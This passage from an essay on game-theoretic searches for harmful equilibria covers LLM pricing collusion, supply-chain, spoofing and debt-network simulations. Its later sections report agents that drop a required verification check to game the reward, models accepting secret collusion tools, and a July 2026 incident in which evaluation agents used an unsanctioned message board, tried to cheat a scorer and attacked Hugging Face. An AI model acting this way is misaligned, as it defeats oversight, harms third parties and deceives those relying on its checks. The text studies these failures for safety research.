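A patient agent earns more than a myopic one whatever the rival uses, so in the only equilibrium both firms use patient agents, and prices end up 22% above the competitive level. Mixing patient and myopic agents weakens collusion, but the firm with the myopic agent would gain by rewriting its prompt to make the agent patient. When only one seller sees its rival's prices, that seller earns 0.28 and the other earns 0.25. When both see them, each earns 0.33, so both would gain if the better-informed seller shared its data. Keppo and colleagues suggest that regulators could restrict data sharing and encourage firms to use different algorithms. At least for data, it may take a rule to preserve the differences between firms, because firms would profit from removing them.

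Keppo and colleagues also ran five trials per condition with GPT-5-mini, where two patient agents settled at a price of 2.31, well above the monopoly price of 1.92. At that price each seller earns only about 0.24, which gives a collusion index of 14%, yet customers lose about one and a half times as much as they would under monopoly. An analyst who relied on the index would rate this as mild collusion, which is a clear reason to measure harm separately from payoffs.

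When two patient GPT-5-mini agents were instructed not to collude, the price fell to about 1.04, barely above cost. This instruction would be hard to sustain without enforcement, because a seller that dropped it and charged about 1.33 would more than triple its profit even if its rival stayed at 1.04.

### Optimising a prompt that both sellers share

In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) used a language model to write instructions for pricing agents. Two GPT-5.2 agents with the same instructions competed in four simulated markets for 30 periods each. The model then read the records and revised the instructions to raise the sellers' total profit, without using specific prices or passing secret signals. Tian repeated this for three rounds and tested the resulting instructions in four new markets.

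The agents already priced above the competitive level before any optimisation. Optimisation did not significantly change their total profit, but it moved the agents' profits closer, on average, to their shares of the monopoly profit (p = 0.03 for the third round against the start). For example, if each agent's share is 10, moving from profits of 12 and 4 to 8 and 8 leaves the total unchanged but halves the average distance from 10. Prices also became steadier, and both effects carried over to the new markets. The agents' final instructions were to keep a steady discount relative to the competitor, avoid identical prices and retreat quickly when a price rise lost too many customers.

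This is evidence that optimisation can stabilise collusion, but not that it leaves customers worse off than the original agents did. It also doesn't show whether the result is an equilibrium. Both sellers always receive the same new instructions, and the optimiser is set to raise their joint profit, so the procedure resembles a cartel with one adviser more than two competing firms. To test for an equilibrium, Tian could freeze one seller's instructions and optimise the other's for its own profit, as a prompt-searching oracle would.

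### The missing oracle and the third seller

Luo and colleagues found harmful equilibria, and also found changes in cost, time horizon and starting estimates that weaken them. But they measured regret only against the meta-strategies they had listed, without a response oracle to add new ones, and the UCB result shows that adding just one can matter a lot.

To sort the policies, they had already calculated an exact best response to each one, which is part of what an oracle needs. This is feasible because two sellers with 15 prices each have only 225 possible situations. But a best response to a fixed policy may stop working once that policy starts to learn, so a new strategy would have to train against opponents that keep adapting for 10,000 rounds. If it earned clearly more than 0.28 against fast colluding policies, the pure equilibrium of those policies would no longer be an equilibrium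 of the base game.

All their games also have just two sellers. With five interchangeable sellers, the ten meta-strategies would give 2,002 profiles instead of 55, which is still manageable. The policies are a bigger obstacle, because a policy that responds to every seller's last price would have to cover 759,375 situations instead of 225. Calvano and colleagues found substantial collusion among three or four identical Q-learning programs, and Keppo and colleagues found it among three language-model agents, but neither study let the firms choose their strategies.

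## What the method finds in simulated markets

Beyond two-seller markets, researchers have studied harm mainly with hand-written trading agents, in simulations of supply chains, stock exchanges and debts between banks.

### A race to buy parts

The computer-manufacturing game mentioned earlier comes from the Trading Agent Competition, a research tournament for automated traders. In the 2003 version, six agents each ran a manufacturer for 220 simulated days, buying parts from eight suppliers and competing for customers' PC orders. An agent's payoff was its total profit, with no credit for unsold stock.

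Suppliers set their prices by a formula. If *b* is a part's base price,

$$\text{price} = b\left(1 - 0.5 \times \frac{\text{free capacity}}{\text{total capacity}}\right)$$

On day 0, the first day, all capacity is available, so every part costs half its base price, the lowest it will ever be. An agent that orders early saves money and leaves its rivals with less capacity and higher prices. But nobody knows yet how many PCs customers will want. If every agent stocks up and demand turns out to be low, the agents have already paid for the parts, so they keep cutting PC prices, even below what they need to make a profit.

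*Strategic Interactions in the TAC 2003 Supply Chain Tournament* describes how Estelle, Vorobeychik and colleagues noticed that the rules gave agents an incentive to buy heavily on day 0, and then watched the behaviour spread through the preliminary rounds. By the second seeding round, every agent ranked above their own, Deep Maize, was doing it.

To find out whether this was an equilibrium, they wrote two versions of Deep Maize. The aggressive version orders large quantities on day 0, and the baseline version treats day 0 like any other day. Six interchangeable agents choosing between two strategies give seven possible profiles. The researchers ran each profile at least 30 times, then adjusted profits for luck in customer demand. One run takes about an hour. For later versions of the game, Jordan, Kiekintveld and Wellman reserved seven processors per run, one for each agent and one for the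 server (*Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the TAC Supply Chain Game*, 2007).

The only pure equilibrium has four aggressive agents and two baseline ones. In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent is aggressive with probability 0.82 and loses $9.59 million on average. Each extra aggressive agent lowers the group's combined profit by about $20.9 million. By that estimate, six baseline agents would each earn about $7.5 million. According to Wellman and colleagues, the analysis helped explain why the 2003 tournament was prone to ruinous price cutting.

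For the second semi-final, the team gave Deep Maize a way to block the rush. On day 0 it asked every supplier for 85,000 units of each part, about 170 days of output, by day 30. No supplier could deliver that many, but each reserved capacity while waiting for a reply, so agents whose requests came later that day got no useful offers. Deep Maize then accepted only the parts that could arrive by day 30. Agents averaged a profit of $7.02 million in Deep Maize's heat and a loss of $17.51 million in the other. This comparison is weak evidence because the two heats had different competitors. The controlled simulations are more convincing, since the two symmetric equilibria with one blocking agent present had average profits of $5.92 million and $7.01 million.

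Estelle and colleagues also let all six agents choose between aggressive, baseline and blocking strategies. Four of the 28 profiles are pure equilibria, and each includes one to three blocking agents. The profile with four aggressive and two baseline agents is no longer an equilibrium. It was stable in the smaller table only because that table left out blocking.

The harm in this game falls on the players themselves. Customers presumably benefited from cheap PCs, but Estelle and colleagues compare only the manufacturers' profits. If harm were measured by the prices customers paid, blocking might be the harmful strategy.

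### Changing a rule and solving again

The organisers considered the day-0 rush a design flaw. For 2004 they changed how suppliers set prices and began charging for storage. When the rush continued in the qualifying round, they raised the storage charge fivefold. Even so, excluding games with blocking, day-0 orders were 14% higher than in 2003.

Kiekintveld, Vorobeychik and Wellman, in *An Analysis of the 2004 Supply Chain Management Trading Agent Competition*, investigated whether any storage charge would have worked. Their approach, empirical mechanism design, treats each setting θ of a rule as a separate game. The designer chooses θ, the agents see it and choose their strategies, and the analyst estimates and solves the game for each θ. If a setting has several equilibria, the analyst can judge it by the worst one. With a harm measure *H*, the designer's problem is then

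$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\sigma \in E_0(\theta)} H(\sigma, \theta)$$

where $E_0(\theta)$ is the set of equilibria under θ.

A regulator could charge a fee for using the shared feed in the ten-agent data-feed game. When all ten agents share the feed, each earns 4.6 minus the fee, compared with 3 from an independent source. Any fee up to 1.6 leaves the harmful equilibrium in place, with a harm of 100, and any higher fee removes it. With a fee of 1.5, replicator dynamics reaches the harmful equilibrium only if agents start out using the feed more than 97% of the time. An analyst who solved the new game from ten random starting points would have about a 75% chance of missing it and might conclude that the fee had worked, even though if all ten agents were already on the feed, none would gain by leaving.

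In the supply-chain study, each of the six agents ran Deep Maize with its day-0 orders multiplied by 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 or 1.5. Kiekintveld and colleagues tested annual storage charges of 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200%, with 462 possible profiles at each charge. They ran 2,670 games over six months, covering about 10% of the profiles. They searched the profiles by testing deviations from the most stable ones found so far, and separately fitted three regression models to a small random sample.

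The measure of early buying was the sum of the six agents' multipliers. A total of 3 means that about a third of the suppliers' capacity is committed for the whole game. Under all the methods, higher storage charges reduced early buying, but not by enough. For the charge used in the 2004 finals, the methods predicted a total between 3.0 and 4.5, and the real agents bought somewhat more than that.

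The target was a total below 2, which was still more than the researchers would have wanted in practice. A linear extrapolation suggested that a charge of 320% would achieve it. When they simulated that charge, the total was still between 2.7 and 3.3, only slightly lower than at 200%. The agents also lost money in almost every game, and an even higher charge would have made the game worse in that respect. Vorobeychik, Kiekintveld and Wellman (2006), in *Empirical Mechanism Design*, likewise concluded that no reasonable setting was likely to stop the excess buying.

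Like any incomplete search, this one could more easily show that a repair fails than that it works. Even the finding that these charges fail is somewhat uncertain, because Kiekintveld and colleagues counted a profile as stable if no deviation tested so far gained more than $2.5 million. That is a loose standard, since the winner of the 2004 final averaged only $10.28 million. Areyan Viqueira and colleagues later applied their accuracy guarantees to empirical mechanism design. These guarantees help with sampling error but not with strategies missing from the table.

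In 2005, the organisers tried a different fix that changed suppliers' behaviour more deeply. According to Jordan and colleagues, this appears to have made day-0 buying much less important.

### False orders on a stock exchange

Most financial exchanges publish an order book, a list of unmatched offers to buy and sell. Traders use it to judge where prices are heading. In spoofing, a manipulator places large buy orders that it intends to cancel. Other traders see what looks like strong demand and raise their bids. The manipulator sells to them at the higher price, then cancels its false orders. The United States outlawed the practice in 2010.

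Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, simulated a market for one security whose underlying value fluctuates around a long-run average. Many ordinary traders receive noisy information about this value and choose between two kinds of strategy. "Zero intelligence" traders ignore the order book and set their price at a random distance from their own valuation. "Heuristic belief learning" traders use recent orders to estimate how likely each price is to match, then choose the price with the highest expected gain. False orders can fool only the second kind. The manipulator places false buy orders just below the best genuine one. It follows a fixed script, so it is part of the environment and not a player in the empirical game.

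The analysis had three stages:

1. Wang and colleagues solved the game without a manipulator. Under a range of market conditions, traders in equilibrium learned from the order book. This made prices more accurate and increased the total gains from trade.
2. They added the manipulator while the traders kept their equilibrium strategies. Prices moved in the direction the manipulator wanted.
3. They solved the game again with the manipulator present. Traders learned from the order book less often but did not give it up. The market kept some of the benefit of learning, but the total gains from trade were lower than without spoofing.

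An ordinary simulation could have produced the second result. The third needed an equilibrium analysis because traders might have responded to spoofing by ignoring the order book, which would have defeated the manipulation. But reading the book remained worthwhile for individual traders, so the market remained open to manipulation.

Wang and colleagues then tested a rule change that hides the best few price levels on each side of the order book. This stops false orders near the best price from misleading anyone, but it also takes information away from honest traders. After solving the game again under the new rule, they found that it can reduce manipulation and benefit traders in some market conditions. They also designed manipulators that place test orders to discover the hidden prices, and found that the effort and risk outweighed the gains. Testing such responses is useful for any rule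 change, because manipulators will adapt to it.

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested two new spoofing strategies in markets with different levels of liquidity, which is how easily traders can buy or sell without moving the price. Spoofing was much less profitable in highly liquid markets and harmed other traders less. An estimate of harm from one simulated market may therefore be far off for another.

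### Cancelling debts between banks

If bank A owes B, B owes C and C owes A, they can simplify their accounts by cancelling the same amount from each debt. Debts of 5, 4 and 2, for example, become 3, 2 and 0. Each bank's net position stays the same, but the cancellation changes the risk from a later bankruptcy. It can remove a path along which losses would have spread, and it can also make the network less able to absorb losses from a failed bank.

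Mayo and Wellman (2021), in *A Strategic Analysis of Portfolio Compression*, modelled this decision as a game among ten firms. The simulator generates debts at random until some of them form a cycle. The firms on the cycle vote on the cancellation without knowing the whole network, and it goes ahead only if all accept. One of two outside investments then fails, and the simulator calculates which debts the firms can pay. Each firm's payoff is what it has left after its debts.

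Firms could always accept a proposed cancellation, always refuse, or follow a simple rule based on their own assets and debts and the size of the cancellation. Mayo and Wellman solved six versions of the game, which differed in how much creditors recover from an insolvent firm, and used player reduction for two of them. In most versions, firms in equilibrium used rules that depended on local information. When creditors recovered nothing, the equilibrium was for every firm to accept.

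To measure harm, they ran the game 10,000 times and compared the firms' total equity after the vote with the better of two outcomes:

$$P = \frac{E_{\text{vote}}}{\max\{E_{\text{cancel}},\, E_{\text{keep}}\}}$$

The paper calls this the price of anarchy and reports that it is "high". This ratio is the inverse of the one defined earlier, so a high value means little harm. The average was close to 1 in all six versions, so letting firms decide for themselves did the network little harm.

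This is encouraging, but a ratio near 1 may mean either that the firms vote well or that the vote makes little difference. If total equity is 100 with cancellation and 98 without it, any voting rule scores at least 0.98, however badly the firms choose. An average can also hide rare disasters. A bad vote that destroyed half the equity in one network out of 1,000 would lower the average by only 0.0005.

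### Whether anyone suspected the harm beforehand

In all four main studies, the researchers suspected the harm before they solved the game.

| Study | Suspected harm | Source of the suspicion | Result of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estelle and colleagues | Losses from early buying | The rules and preliminary rounds | The losses occur in equilibrium, and blocking prevents them |
| Kiekintveld and colleagues | Continued early buying | The 2003 tournament | No storage charge tested was enough |
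| Wang and colleagues | Price manipulation | Real cases and existing law | Traders remain vulnerable, and hiding some orders can help |
| Mayo and Wellman | Losses spreading between firms | Earlier research on debt networks | Little average loss from letting firms decide |

In all four cases, the problem was suspected beforehand rather than discovered by the search. These studies are good evidence that the method can explain a known problem, estimate its size and test a remedy, but not that it can uncover a harmful equilibrium nobody had thought of. This is largely because researchers choose which strategies to include. For example, someone had to recognise that aggressive buying might matter before adding it to the table.

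A 2007 study by Jordan and colleagues analysed six programs that different teams had entered in the 2005 tournament. They reduced the game to three players and ran each of its 56 profiles at least 28 times. Each program did poorly when many copies of it competed, which the tournament had not shown because each team entered its own program. In three of the four least stable profiles, every player used the same program, and a player could gain at least $4.4 million by switching. But these profiles are far from equilibrium, so a team would have good reason to change its program.

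Learning agents may produce harmful strategies that nobody programmed. In *Spoofing and Manipulating* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2024), trading algorithms learn to manipulate the order book unintentionally, through sequences of actions that are manipulative only in combination. The paper is not an empirical-game study and doesn't establish whether this behaviour would persist if firms could choose other algorithms. An analyst could test this by adding the learned strategies to a table like the one Wang and colleagues built and training new responses to them.

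## From simulated equilibria to deployed agents

When Estelle and colleagues analysed the supply-chain tournament, they ran the same game the tournament used. An analyst studying deployed AI agents has only a model of the market or network in which the agents will act, and so may find harmful equilibria that don't exist in the real system and may miss others that do.

### Four gaps

The ten-agent data-feed game can illustrate four ways in which simulation and deployment may differ.

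| Gap | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The simulator differs from the world | Real agents can message one another, but simulated ones can't | Seven agents can agree to move to the feed, so all-independent may break down |
| Strategies are missing | Real agents can check the feed against a second source | All-shared may stop being an equilibrium |
| Payoffs are wrong | Each other user adds 0.2 to an agent's payoff, not 0.4 | All-shared stops being an equilibrium |
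| Agents don't play equilibria | Agents keep their default source without comparing payoffs | Four agents may stay on the feed, although each would gain by leaving |

An analyst can put rough numbers on the first three gaps. Suppose a profile has an estimated regret of *r*, from payoffs accurate to within ε. Let *d* be the largest difference between a payoff in the simulator and the same payoff in deployment. Let *g* be the most that a missing strategy could earn beyond the best strategy in the table. By the same argument as for sampling error, the profile's regret in deployment is at most

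$$r + 2\epsilon + 2d + g$$

In the all-shared profile, an agent that leaves the feed loses 1.6. With accurate sampling and no missing strategies, the profile therefore remains an equilibrium as long as no payoff is off by more than 0.8. This margin is worth reporting with any harmful equilibrium, because an equilibrium with a wide margin can hold even if the simulator's payoffs are fairly inaccurate.

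More simulation reduces ε, but *d* and *g* depend on facts about the real system. To support a claim about one equilibrium, the analyst needs *d* and *g* to be small only around that profile. Concluding that there are no harmful equilibria requires much more, because the simulator has to be right about every profile that could be one, including those nobody has simulated.

The formula leaves out the fourth gap, which is that agents may never reach a low-regret profile, even though they would have little reason to leave it. Several experiments from 2026 bear on whether language-model agents reach such profiles.

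### Choices in a single game

*GT-HarmBench* tested 15 models on 1,535 stories about high-stakes decisions. In one story, two defence ministers each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so the only equilibrium is for both to speed up. Across the 490 stories of this type, both sides cooperated 47% of the time. When the models saw only the payoffs, they chose the equilibrium action about 91% of the time.

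Models also differed widely in the stories, with Claude Opus 4.5 cooperating 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%. Estimates of behaviour based on bare payoffs would therefore be accurate for some models and very inaccurate for others.

The models that cooperated may be failing to play the equilibrium, or they may care about more than the payoffs assigned to them, in which case the analyst has written down the wrong game. Their choices alone can't show which explanation is right. The difference matters less if the player is the firm, because the firm can replace a model that costs it money. But these were one-off decisions, which gave neither the model nor its operator time to learn from the result.

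### A proof about repeated play

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, studied agents that have time to learn. In the proof, each agent holds several hypotheses about how the others play and updates the probability of each hypothesis after every round. It draws one hypothesis according to those probabilities and plays a best response to it. As evidence accumulates, the agent mostly draws hypotheses that predict the others' play correctly, so its responses become nearly optimal. If all the agents do this, their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the repeated game.

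The proof assumes that the game never ends, that agents see every action, and that their initial beliefs give some weight to what the others really do. It also excludes a class of games that includes rock-paper-scissors. "Eventually" may be a long time, as Babichenko's results on slow learning suggest.

Kang then ran Qwen 3.5-27B, an open-weight model, in five repeated games, with each agent playing a copy of itself. One agent chose actions directly, one predicted the opponent's next move and responded to it, and one inferred the opponent's whole strategy and planned ahead. Kang reports that the simulations confirmed the theory's predictions that looking one move ahead is enough to settle on an equilibrium of the single round, but that sustaining a pattern that depends on future rewards and punishments takes planning.

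The planning version has the best-response step built into its decision procedure, so its success is weaker evidence about how models behave without that step. The result also doesn't predict which of a repeated game's many equilibria the agents will reach. It may even be a reason for concern, since agents need to plan ahead to sustain collusion.

### Agents that learn to skip a check

*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the pricing study's) provides clearer evidence that agents can drift to a harmful equilibrium on their own. Two agents work together for ten episodes. In each, both complete a task and then accept or reject the other's work. An agent may accept only after receiving the other's complete work log. But the logs usually run to thousands of characters and the agents can send only about a thousand, so following the rules means always rejecting.

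The feedback, however, gives a verdict 10 points if it matches whether the work was correct, even if the agent never saw the log. If the other agent is right with probability *p*, accepting earns 10*p* on average and rejecting earns 10(1 − *p*). The untrained model solved about 87% of its tasks, so accepting earned about 8.7 points and rejecting about 1.3. Accepting is therefore better whatever the other agent does, and in the only equilibrium of a single episode, both agents accept work without having seen the log. They score well, but about 13% of the work they approve is wrong.

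Two copies of Qwen3.6-27B followed the rules in the first episode but stopped after an average of two rejections that the feedback had marked as wrong, often after writing themselves a note that relaxed the rule. Both accepted without the log 65% of the time over ten episodes, and 97.5% after the sixth. Across ten models from an earlier study of the same game, the ten-episode rate ranged from 14% for Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

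Luo, Fu and colleagues then trained the model on 192 shorter interactions, rewarding verdicts based on the evidence behind them. The rate fell from 65% to 1% even though the agents saw the same feedback as before, and there was no detectable loss in task performance. The payoffs still favoured accepting, so the harmful equilibrium remained, but the trained agents rarely played it.

The low rate depends on operators continuing to use the trained model. An operator that cared only about the score would gain by going back to the untrained model, while one that wanted the work checked would not. An analyst therefore has to decide whose payoff to use before predicting whether the improvement will last.

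### Agents that overload a shared resource

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) ran an experiment 43 times, for 30 to 100 rounds each. In each round, three or four language-model agents decided whether to request a resource that could serve only one or two of them. Agents that requested it won if demand stayed within capacity, and agents that stayed out won if demand exceeded capacity. An agent gained 1 point for a win and lost 1 for a loss. The agents could see recent demand but could not communicate.

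With four agents and a capacity of two, larger models such as GPT-4 overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller models such as GPT-3.5 did so in 53.8%. Agents that each made a request with probability one half would overload it in 31.25% of rounds. Mori and Johnson conclude that smarter agents can do worse collectively, though they acknowledge that prompts and other settings also varied between runs.

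But the random benchmark is not an equilibrium. If the other three agents each request half the time, a request wins 50% of the time and staying out wins only 12.5%, so every agent would gain by requesting more often. For all four to be indifferent, each must request with probability *p*, where

$$(1-p)^3 + 3p(1-p)^2 = p^3$$

The left side is the chance that a request wins, and the right side is the chance that staying out wins. The solution is *p* ≈ 0.65, which overloads the system in 57% of rounds. Self-interest can therefore explain an overload rate near 54% without any failure of reasoning.

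Other equilibria of the one-round game can produce any overload rate. For example, two agents could always request, one never, and the fourth with any probability *q* from 0 to 1. The fourth agent loses either way, since its own request would cause the overload, and none of the others gains by changing. The system is then overloaded with probability *q*. The overload rate alone therefore isn't enough to tell whether the agents are in equilibrium.

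Some of the groups were clearly not in equilibrium. When three agents shared a capacity of one and were all prompted to be optimistic, they overloaded the system in 89% of rounds. If they made requests independently and at the same rate, that rate was about 80%. A request would then have won only 4% of the time and staying out 64%, so any one agent could have quadrupled its wins by never requesting. An operator could make that change by editing one prompt, so the pattern might not last in deployment.

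The 72.5% overload rate deserves some caution because it seems incompatible with another figure, if both come from the same runs. Nineteen of the 20 large-model agents in four-agent runs belonged to a cluster whose members made requests during an overload in an average of 21% of rounds. But an overload with four agents needs at least three requests, so a 72.5% overload rate implies that agents made requests during an overload in an average of at least 54% of rounds.

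### Accepting an offer to collude

A payoff table includes only the strategies the analyst expects agents to be willing to use. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tested whether models would accept an unfair advantage when offered one. In a bluffing card game and a resource-sharing game, each with four players, an agent could accept a private message channel or secret strategic hints. It then chose a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed.

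The offer described the tools as secret and unfair to the other players. Ten of twelve models still accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The exceptions, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every such offer but often accepted when the wording was neutral. Claude then accepted the channel 100% of the time and the hints 49% of the time. An analyst therefore shouldn't drop a harmful strategy from the table just because a model refused it under one wording.

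Removing the instruction to maximise survival and points from the prompt changed how some models behaved. GPT-4.1 accepted the hints 14% of the time, down from 100%, but still always accepted the channel. All eight open-weight models behaved as before.

One model's refusal can also prevent an alliance. GPT-4.1 chose Claude as its partner in 97% of the cases where it accepted the hints. Claude refused, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's hint offers led to a working alliance. The mix of models in a deployment may therefore matter as much as any one model's tendency to form alliances.

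When four small models did form alliances, the allies coordinated against the other players and opened lasting score gaps. This is consistent with a harmful equilibrium, but Zeng and Rudzicz didn't test whether an ally could have gained by betraying its partner, or whether the other players could have protected themselves by playing differently.

### The July 2026 incident

A real incident is a harder test than any of these games. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI systems, relied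 heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and warns that those it used probably made some errors.

A simulator built from the evaluation's design would probably not have contained the message board, because the design called for isolated agents and the board ran through shared infrastructure that existed for another purpose. An analyst would have modelled each agent separately, so PSRO could not have found the board. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay by one of the investigators, suggests that even specialists did not expect the attack.

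Testing the agents on a copy of the real infrastructure would have had a better chance, because the copy would have included the channel even if nobody had thought to add it. But the test would also have had to run for days with many agents in parallel, since a single agent would have had no other agent at the other end of the channel.

One agent's transcript from 26 June already mentions a message board. OpenAI replaced the shared system on 6 July, which erased those messages, and restarted its experiments the next day. Agents were using a new board by 8 July. An analyst who had read the June transcript could have added a message channel to the simulator before the July evaluation.

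Even with the channel, the analyst might have got the payoffs wrong. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for ways to cheat the scorer. They soon found answers the scorer would have accepted, but wrongly believed that it also checked how they had obtained them. An analyst who used the real scoring rule would have expected the agents to submit these answers and stop. According to METR, the agents attacked mainly to learn more about how the scorer worked. To predict the attack, the analyst would have needed the payoffs the agents *believed* they faced.

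Some agents also ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. For an agent that cares only about its own score, this makes sense only when it thinks its task is already lost, and some agents used that argument to persuade others to take part. METR also found that the agents were generally inclined to help their peers, which a payoff table based on individual scores would leave out.

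Nobody can tell whether the attack was an equilibrium. Activity peaked on 11 July. Many agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. The use of message boards looks more persistent, because agents built a new one within days of losing the last. An analyst could at least have tested whether an agent that found such a board would gain by using it.

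### Failures that are not equilibria

Some harm occurs without any stable pattern behind it, so an equilibrium search can miss it even if the simulator and payoffs are accurate.

| Failure | Example | Why an equilibrium search may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade | In a network of debts, one bank's failure causes others | The harm occurs in a few runs and barely changes the average |
| Shared fault | Agents built on the same model make the same mistake at once | The search assumes that agents randomise independently |
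| Transient | The July attack peaked and faded within days | The harm comes before play settles, or play never settles |
| Mistaken expectations | Two drivers each expect the other to give way | Each responds well to a false belief, and they crash |

*GT-HarmBench* found that letting models communicate made outcomes worse in its stories based on chicken, though an analyst who looked only at the equilibria would have expected it to help. Both sides refused to give way in 6% of cases without communication, 26% when the models could first exchange non-binding messages, and 38% with contracts that were supposed to bind them. Models that heard the other side would give way often went straight ahead.

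Shared faults can greatly increase harm without changing how often any one agent acts. Mori and Johnson give the variance of total demand when *N* agents each act with probability *p* and every pair has correlation ρ:

$$\text{variance} = Np(1-p)\,[1 + (N-1)\rho]$$

In the earlier example, 100 agents each use a shared service half the time, and the service fails if 60 or more use it at once. If the agents choose independently, the service fails in 2.8% of runs. A correlation of 0.1 between each pair of agents' choices multiplies the variance of the number of users by almost 11 and raises the failure rate to roughly 28%, based on a normal approximation. The average number of users is still 50, so an analyst who checked only average use would see no change.

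A simulator can reveal many of these failures if the analyst uses it for more than solving games. The analyst can introduce faults, give several agents the same error, and record the peak harm in each run as well as the average. Measuring harm from the first round, before the agents have had time to learn, also helps.

### The case for looking anyway

Defenders of equilibrium analysis can reply that equilibria are the failures most likely to last, and the peer-checking game supports this. After the untrained model accepted work without the log and was rewarded, it did so again in the next episode 98% of the time.

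A harmful equilibrium also gives investigators specific predictions to check about which strategies the agents use, what each would lose by switching, and how much harm results. In a limited trial, an operator could start real agents on those strategies and see whether they keep them, then switch one agent to a different strategy and see whether it switches back. If agents abandon the original strategies immediately, comparing their payoffs with the simulated ones may reveal which assumption was wrong.

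This reply is convincing when the analyst has found a harmful equilibrium, but much less so when the search has found none. The operator then has no particular pattern to try, and the value of the result depends on how often the search would have found a harmful equilibrium if one existed.

### Measuring recall with planted equilibria

Researchers could estimate that detection rate by hiding harmful equilibria in simulators and counting how many a search finds:

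1. One team builds a game with a harmful equilibrium and confirms it by testing every deviation. This is easiest in small games or games with payoffs given by a formula.
2. The team also builds decoys, which are equally harmful profiles that some agent would gain by leaving.
3. A second team receives the simulator and the harm measure, but not the harmful strategies. It searches with a fixed budget of simulation and training.
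4. The teams count the planted equilibria that the search found and the decoys that it wrongly reported as stable.

The planted equilibria should range from easy to hard to find. In the peer-checking game, a single agent gains by skipping the check on its own, so an ordinary response oracle should find the harmful equilibrium quickly. The data-feed game is harder to search from the all-independent profile, because at least seven agents have to change strategy together. Equilibria that depend on grim trigger or on messages are harder still, because those strategies and messages have no value until other agents respond to them. Designers could also vary the margin by which agents prefer to stay in the equilibrium and how rarely the harm occurs.

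A variant of the peer-checking game could supply both plants and decoys. Suppose accepting correct work earns 1 and accepting wrong work costs 1 + λ, while rejecting costs 1 if the work was correct and earns 1 if it was wrong. Luo, Fu and colleagues show that accepting without evidence is the better choice only when

$$\lambda < \frac{4p-2}{1-p}$$

With *p* = 0.87, the limit is about 11.4, so a game with λ = 5 has the harmful equilibrium and one with λ = 20 doesn't, although the two games look almost identical to the search team.

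A small test gives only a rough estimate of recall. If a search found all of 20 independently planted equilibria, the analyst could be 95% confident only that its recall on similar games was above 86%. Raising the 86% to 95% at the same confidence would require the search to find all of about 60 planted equilibria.

The bigger limitation is the restriction to "similar games". Designers can plant only harms they have thought of, so high recall on planted harms may be weak evidence that a search would find failures like the July message board. Real surprises would make better test cases. For example, researchers could give a modern search the 2003 supply-chain simulator with only the baseline strategy and see whether it discovers the rush to buy parts on day 0. The search team would need to know nothing about the tournament, but any language model used as an oracle might have been trained on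 accounts of it.

It is unclear whether anyone has run such a test. The recall tests by Wellman and colleagues and the comparisons of reduced and full games by Wiedenbeck and Wellman come close, but neither study hid a harmful equilibrium and tested whether a search could discover the strategies behind it.
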